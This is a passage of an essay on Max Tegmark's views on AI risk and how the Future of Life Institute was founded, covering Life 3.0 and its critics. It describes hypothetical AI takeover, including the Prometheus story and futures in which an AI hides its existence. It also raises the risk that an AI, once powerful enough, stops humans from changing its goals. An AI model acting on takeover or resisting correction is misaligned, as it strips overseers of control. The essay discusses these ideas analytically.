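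Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes Yudkowsky's main concern as how an AI could rewrite its own code and still keep the same preferences. An AI that replaces itself with a cleverer version has to make sure the new version will want the same things, although it can't foresee everything that version will do. Small risks of error add up over many rewrites. A goal with a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred.

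His 2011 talk listed other open problems, including how to work out what a person wants from a realistic model of how that person makes decisions. A commenter in *official videos from the singularity summit* objected that economists already do this when they infer preferences from choices. But people often choose things they regret, so a machine that learned only from choices would learn our mistakes along with our values.

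The 2011 record contains no prediction from Tegmark of when superintelligence would arrive or by what mechanism. His later Edge essay gives a mechanism, borrowed from Good, but still no date. In September 2014, almost three years after the Summit, he took up Yudkowsky's problem in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014). He grants that an AI has a reason to protect its goals, just as a person would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones. But he doubts that the goals would survive, because a more intelligent machine also understands the world better and may discover that its goal makes no sense. For example, an AI tasked with getting as many souls as possible into heaven might start by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learn that there are no souls, and it is unclear what it should do after that.

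His other example is weaker. Evolution shaped us to spread our genes, and once we understood this we went on using contraceptives. Tegmark suggests that an AI might likewise come to find the goal we gave it banal. But people who use contraceptives never had the goal of producing as many offspring as possible. They wanted sex, which used to lead to offspring. So the example shows that selecting for one goal can produce a mind with different goals, which is a serious problem for anyone who trains an AI, but it doesn't show that minds outgrow the goals they have.

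The 2014 paper ends pessimistically. The goals that would stay well defined for a superintelligence are to maximise physical quantities, such as entropy or the computing capacity of the universe. Humans aren't the best way to maximise any of these, so an AI with such a goal could do better by getting rid of us.

None of this shows what Tegmark anticipated in 2011, and even the statements of 2007 and 2013 are hard to score as forecasts. No outcome could refute "It can happen", which has no deadline, or "We really don't know". Tegmark deserves no credit for foreseeing how fast AI would improve, because he didn't try to predict it. It is still possible to check whether the evidence for his claims has become stronger or weaker.

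### How the claims have held up

The claim that physics allows minds beyond ours has held up well. In the Edge essay, Tegmark's examples of machines beating people were chess, a quiz show and driving. By July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. Such results don't establish that a superintelligence is possible, but they make it harder to argue that some kinds of thinking are beyond machines. They don't support the part of the 2007 claim about *sentient* beings, because a correct proof is no evidence that the machine felt anything.

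His complaint about neglect was fair in 2013 but no longer describes public debate. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But signing a statement takes little effort, and the number of signatures doesn't show how much work goes into the problem or how good that work is. Whether the problem still gets too little attention depends on how large the risk is, and people disagree about that.

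Prominent researchers have come to share his view that AI is a grave danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed the statement after leaving Google that spring so he could talk freely about the risks.

A sceptic can answer that these are opinions. No AI has come close to wiping us out in the more than 13 years since the Oxford lecture. Our survival so far is weak evidence about more capable machines, because a machine too weak to overpower us would leave us alive whatever its goals were.

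The sceptic has a point about the ranking. Calling AI the *leading* danger requires comparing it with nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and the 2023 statement only mentions these dangers together, without ranking them. Tegmark's choice of AI as his greatest worry looks more reasonable than it did in 2013, but it is still a judgement.

There is no prediction about consciousness to score. Hut, Alford and Tegmark had already argued about the subject in *On Math, Matter and Mind* (2005), each defending a different view. Mark Alford, a physicist, thought that we could learn as much as we like about the brain without gaining a better foundation for our concepts of mental things. He also wrote that "the machines we currently make are stupid", which is no longer true, but his argument didn't depend on it. Tegmark wrote that he had seen no hard scientific evidence against his own view and that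 many objections seemed to come from vanity and wishful thinking. He thought the success of computers had made his view less implausible. That success is a poor argument against zombies (beings that behave as if they were conscious but aren't), since a zombie would be just as successful.

Tegmark also conceded that his view can never be strictly proved, because he couldn't even prove to his colleagues that he was self-aware. If so, we will never be able to test for certain whether the machines that might succeed us feel anything, however intelligent they are.

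## From the talk to the Future of Life Institute and Life 3.0

In May 2014, less than a year after the Oxford lecture, Tegmark and four others incorporated the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to work on the kind of dangers he had listed in that lecture. The institute's name repeats the first half of the Summit talk's title.

Saying that the talk foreshadowed FLI could mean that its ideas reappear in FLI's work or *Life 3.0*, that some of the people later involved in FLI were at the Summit, or that the talk helped to cause what came later. The causal claim needs the most evidence, because Tegmark could have repeated his ideas and kept seeing the same people even if he had never spoken in New York.

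### How the institute began

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) traces his concern to age fourteen, when he learned about the nuclear arms race. He came to think that technology's power was growing faster than people's wisdom in managing it. He decided to "sneak a chapter" about this into *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), which is otherwise mostly about physics. In that chapter, the book's last, he goes through the possible ends of the universe, argues that we are probably alone, and discusses accidental nuclear war and unfriendly AI.

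His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it. That January, on tour for the book, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, began planning a nonprofit. In their introduction to an interview with Tegmark on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2022) date the resolution to 1 January 2015 and say that it led to FLI's first conference, in Puerto Rico. That date must be a year late, since the conference took months to prepare and was under way by 4 January 2015.

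Chita-Tegmark wanted a positive name, as far as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute". Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they settled on "Life", which also covered more than humans. Tegmark had already given at least two talks called "The Future of Life", so he probably had the phrase in mind, but his account doesn't mention those talks or connect the name with New York.

The other founders joined within about two weeks. On 22 January, the couple recruited Anthony Aguirre over dinner in Santa Cruz. He and Tegmark had been running FQXi, which funds physics research, for years. The following week Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, showed Tegmark round the company's London headquarters. Google had just bought DeepMind for about $650 million, and Tegmark left with a gut feeling that DeepMind's attempt to "solve intelligence" might succeed. The next evening he explained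 the plan to Jaan Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year.

The day after that, Tegmark visited the Science Museum and left in tears. The exhibits had made him wonder whether people were making themselves obsolete after working out that their bodies and minds are a kind of machine. Five days later the couple invited Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student, for sushi, and she became the fifth founder. The five celebrated FLI's incorporation on 23 May.

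FLI's first project was a newspaper article about AI, which Tegmark wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other scientists. FLI's official purpose was broader than AI. Tallinn had also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, and CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes FLI's mission as supporting research and initiatives "for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The mission statement mentions new technologies but not AI specifically, and it does not mention the cosmos. At the launch event, the panel discussed personal genetics as well as AI.

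### Who knew whom

Of the five founders, only Tegmark and Tallinn spoke at the 2011 Summit. MIRI lists Tallinn's talk as "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe". Tallinn praised Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. In 2018 FLI posthumously gave Petrov its yearly award for unsung people who helped to protect the future. FLI records that the first award, in 2017, went to Vasili Arkhipov for his part in averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

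This is weak evidence of a link with the Summit. Yudkowsky had proposed a yearly day in Petrov's honour in 2007, so people in these circles could have heard of Petrov without Tallinn's talk.

Tegmark and Tallinn had almost certainly met before the Summit. Tegmark and Aguirre were among the organisers of *Setting Time Aright*, a conference that FQXi held from 27 August to 1 September 2011. It began with two days aboard a chartered ship from Bergen to Copenhagen. *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), an attendee's blog post, lists Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn among the people there. Three of FLI's five founders were therefore at the same small conference about six weeks before the Summit. Anyone who wasn't a member of FQXi needed an invitation, so one of the organisers may have known Tallinn already.

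FQXi continued to bring Tegmark and Tallinn together. About three weeks before the Skype call, the fourth full day of its January 2014 conference ended with a panel on how "big-picture science thinking" can help society. The FQXi schedule lists Tegmark as moderator and Tallinn as the first panellist. Tallinn was also a partner in FQXi's essay contest that year, "How Should Humanity Steer the Future?"

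Tallinn described his own route into this field in a conversation that Edge published in 2015. In 2009 a lawsuit over Skype kept him from his usual work there, and while looking for something else important to do he read Yudkowsky, who persuaded him that powerful AI would not turn out well by default. He began by donating money, then started introducing people in different organisations to one another, which he called "cross-pollination". He also said that physicists are over-represented in the field. He had studied physics himself, and thought it trains people to look at the world neutrally.

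Other Summit speakers attended FLI's events. Four of the eight people on the superintelligence panel in Puerto Rico (Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Vinge and DeepMind's Shane Legg) had spoken at a Summit. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Dileep George, who were all on the 2011 programme, came to FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. But few people worked on the long-term future of AI in 2011, so anyone who organised a large meeting on it would have invited many of the same people.

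### Which ideas came back

| | 2007 essay | 2011 talk | 2013 lecture | *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014) | *Life 3.0* (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being alone | Probably nobody else in the observable universe has telescopes | Probably nobody else in the region we can reach | Neighbours are probably very far away | As in the lecture | As in 2007 |
| Cosmic potential | Life could settle much of the observable universe | Long time scale only | The universe's fate and our survival | Life could spread through space | A whole chapter |
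| AI risk | Absent | Not on record | His greatest worry | One of the main dangers | The main subject |
| Consciousness as the source of meaning | Yes | Not on record | Implied by his fear of unconscious robots | Yes | Yes |

The surviving reports of the talk support the first row of the table and part of the second. They also mention the danger that humanity poses to itself, which is not in the table. This danger is the talk's closest connection with FLI, which has worked on nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI.

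The 2007 essay anticipates *Life 3.0* much more closely than the talk does. At the end of the book's chapter on consciousness, Tegmark repeats almost exactly what he had written ten years earlier: there can be no meaning without consciousness, so he sees "conscious beings giving meaning to our Universe". He adds that as machines outthink us, we can take comfort in being *Homo sentiens*, the species that feels, more than *Homo sapiens*, the species that thinks. That comfort is weak if advanced machines turn out to be conscious, as he also expected, because they could then match us at feeling too.

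### Did the talk cause anything?

There is no direct evidence that the talk led to FLI's founding. Tegmark's account of the founding doesn't mention the Summit, but he also leaves out the panel with Tallinn, which seems more relevant to the pledge than anything in the Science Museum, so the omission proves little by itself.

The case for the Summit as a whole is slightly better. In 2007 Tegmark didn't include AI among the dangers, but by June 2013 it worried him most. In between, in October 2011, he was on the same programme as Yudkowsky and Tallinn, who both took the danger from AI seriously.

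But other influences fall in the same period. Hassabis visited Tegmark at MIT in about early 2012. Tegmark had also known Bostrom since at least 2005, and Bostrom had been writing about AI for years. Tallinn is perhaps the most likely influence, because he had set out to spread these arguments and Tegmark continued to credit him. In a TED talk (subtitles on Amara), Tegmark borrows Tallinn's comparison of AI to rocketry, where a powerful engine isn't enough because somebody also has to steer.

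FLI is much more likely to have grown out of FQXi than out of the Summit. FQXi gave Tegmark his partnership with Aguirre, regular contact with Tallinn, and experience in awarding grants. Tegmark says that FLI could open its first grant competition so quickly only because he and Aguirre had spent a decade running similar ones for physicists.

### What *Life 3.0* adds

The title refers to three stages of life. Tegmark calls a creature's body its hardware, and its knowledge and skills its software. Life 1.0, such as a bacterium, can change them only by evolving. Humans are Life 2.0. We can rewrite much of our software, for example by learning French, but are mostly stuck with our hardware, though someone with an artificial knee might count as 2.1. Life 3.0 could redesign both. This is a tidier version of the two-step route to superintelligence in the 2007 essay.

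The book opens with a story about the Omega Team, a group inside a company who build an AI called Prometheus that is good at programming AI, and who hide from their colleagues how far they have got. Prometheus improves itself within a day. Tegmark then takes the reader through a takeover in stages:

1. Prometheus does small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team doubles its money every eight hours, until it is making about $1 million a day and can't grow further without attracting notice.
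2. It makes animated films and series, which bring in over $100 million a day within three months.
3. It designs inventions, which the team releases through companies that seem unconnected.
4. The team sets up excellent free news channels to gain people's trust. About two years after launching Prometheus, it starts using them to persuade.
5. Parties with the team's slogans win elections, governments shrink, and an alliance of the team's companies becomes a world government in all but name.

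The story dramatizes a warning from Tegmark's 2013 Edge essay about whoever or whatever controlled such machines. The human team stays in charge throughout. It keeps Prometheus off the internet because it can't be sure what Prometheus's goals will become, but no one can be sure what the team wants either. By the end, the team could help life flourish throughout the cosmos for billions of years, and Tegmark leaves open whether it will.

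He then describes twelve futures for the next 10,000 years. Two of them, "conquerors" and "descendants", have the names he used in the 2013 essay for the bad and good ways machines might replace us. In others, people and machines coexist. An AI might govern everyone as a benevolent dictator, look after us while hiding its existence, keep some of us as a zookeeper keeps animals, or do nothing except stop anyone from building a rival. People might also keep a superintelligence as a slave.

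Four of the futures have no superintelligence. In the "egalitarian utopia", people live peacefully alongside cyborgs and minds copied into computers. In the other three, a surveillance state bans research into it, society goes back to simpler technology, or we destroy ourselves first. A society that gave up advanced technology might be happy for a very long time, but it would never leave Earth and would end when Earth became uninhabitable. Under the cosmic argument, the lost potential would make that an existential catastrophe, even if nobody living in it noticed anything wrong.

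Chapter 6 explains the physics behind the 2007 claim that life could spread through space. Since $E = mc^2$, matter contains far more energy than we get out of it. Burning petrol releases less than a billionth of this energy, and fusing hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases about 0.7%. A small black hole slowly radiates its mass away, so a civilization that kept feeding one matter could in principle convert most of that matter into energy. It could also surround a star with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that catches all the star's light. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's. To reach other stars, a ship could use a thin sail pushed by a laser at home, so it would not need to carry fuel.

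Tegmark's point is that none of this breaks a known law of physics. This makes the hopeful part of his argument more concrete than it was in 2007, but showing that something is physically possible is still far from showing that somebody will build it.

The most practical addition is about goal alignment, the task of giving a machine goals that match ours. Tegmark divides it into getting an AI to learn our goals, adopt them and retain them. Learning is hard because people leave so much of what they want unsaid. For example, a passenger who asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible doesn't want to arrive covered in vomit and followed by police helicopters. Adoption is harder, because there may be only a short period when the machine is clever enough to understand our goals but not yet powerful enough to stop us from changing its own. Tegmark had been pessimistic about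 retention in 2014.

### The critics

Keating (2018), in *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, was persuaded by the case that AI could ruin us. The reviewer for New Left Review, a British journal of left-wing politics, was much more critical of the book, complaining that Tegmark offers "more detail about the structure of the Milky Way" than about how machine-learning systems work, and still less about their role in global capitalism. The reviewer also said that Tegmark treats the laws of physics as the only limits that matter and ignores engineering difficulties.

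This is a bit unfair as a description of the whole book. Only one of its eight chapters is mainly about the cosmos, and chapter 3 deals with laws, weapons, jobs and wages. *When Machines Run Amok*, another review, says that most of the book is about what could go wrong, beginning with unemployment. The Omega story is also about corporate power. The team's companies win over the poor by sharing a modest part of their profits, which is cheap because, as Tegmark notes, the poorest half of the world's people had been earning only about 4% of global income.

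But the Omegas' power comes from Prometheus's brilliance. A reader learns little from this about why real companies build AI, who owns it or who pays for it, so the complaint about capitalism mostly stands. Tegmark later moved towards it, and in the 2022 interview with Wiblin and Harris he compared the large technology companies with tobacco companies that had captured their regulators.

The reviewer also attacked Tegmark's claim that intelligence "needs no body, only an internet connection". Alan Turing showed that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. The reviewer pointed out that this doesn't show that a machine could learn about the world from Wikipedia and Twitter without touching anything. That is logically correct, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what would happen. By 2022 a language model with no physical experience of mountains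 could work out the capital of the state to the east of the one with "this mountain with the faces on it" (Mount Rushmore is in South Dakota, so the answer is Saint Paul, Minnesota).

Tegmark told the interviewers that this was the worst case, because he had hoped that progress would be slower and would come from systems people understood. Instead, engineers had made progress by adding data and computing power to what he called black boxes. So the reviewer did have a point, because the details of machine learning that Tegmark passed over in 2017 turned out to matter a great deal for whether anyone can check a machine's goals.

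### What became of FLI, and of the cosmic argument

FLI's first aim was to make research on AI safety respectable. It banned journalists from the Puerto Rico conference and worded the resulting open letter mildly, using no word more alarming than "pitfalls". More than 8,000 people signed the letter. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, although a week before the conference he had worried that a safety programme might create a false sense of security and let reckless developers carry on. About 300 teams applied for roughly $100 million, and 37 won grants in 2015. Two years later, at Asilomar, FLI polled the participants on a list of principles for AI and kept only those that at least 90% supported. By then FLI could include superintelligence and existential risk openly in the list.

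FLI has since become more confrontational. In a March 2023 open letter, it asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories didn't pause. In October 2025 its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. In September 2026, FLI's *Our people* page listed all five founders on the board, with Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as chair. Of the 40 staff on the page, 22 worked on policy, including one who built coalitions with organised labour. Another of the 40 was a liaison to religious groups.

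The cosmic argument has almost no place in this work. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* refers to "all life on earth" and to people not yet born, but not to the galaxies or to our being alone. Tegmark kept using the argument under his own name. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, an essay for Edge that also appeared on the Institute's website, he wrote that after 13.8 billion years we can choose between letting life flourish for billions more and going extinct. He was less exact about the deadline than in 2007, writing that the choice would come "probably within centuries or even decades", not necessarily in this century.

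FLI doesn't need the argument to oppose superintelligence. If a machine might kill everyone now alive, that is reason enough to be careful, whether or not anyone lives in the Andromeda galaxy. But the argument could still strengthen the case for waiting. To someone who thinks life has a billion years ahead of it, a ten-year delay gives up a hundred-millionth of the future and is worth it for even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing the rest. A person with a fatal illness that a better AI might have cured in time would weigh the delay differently.
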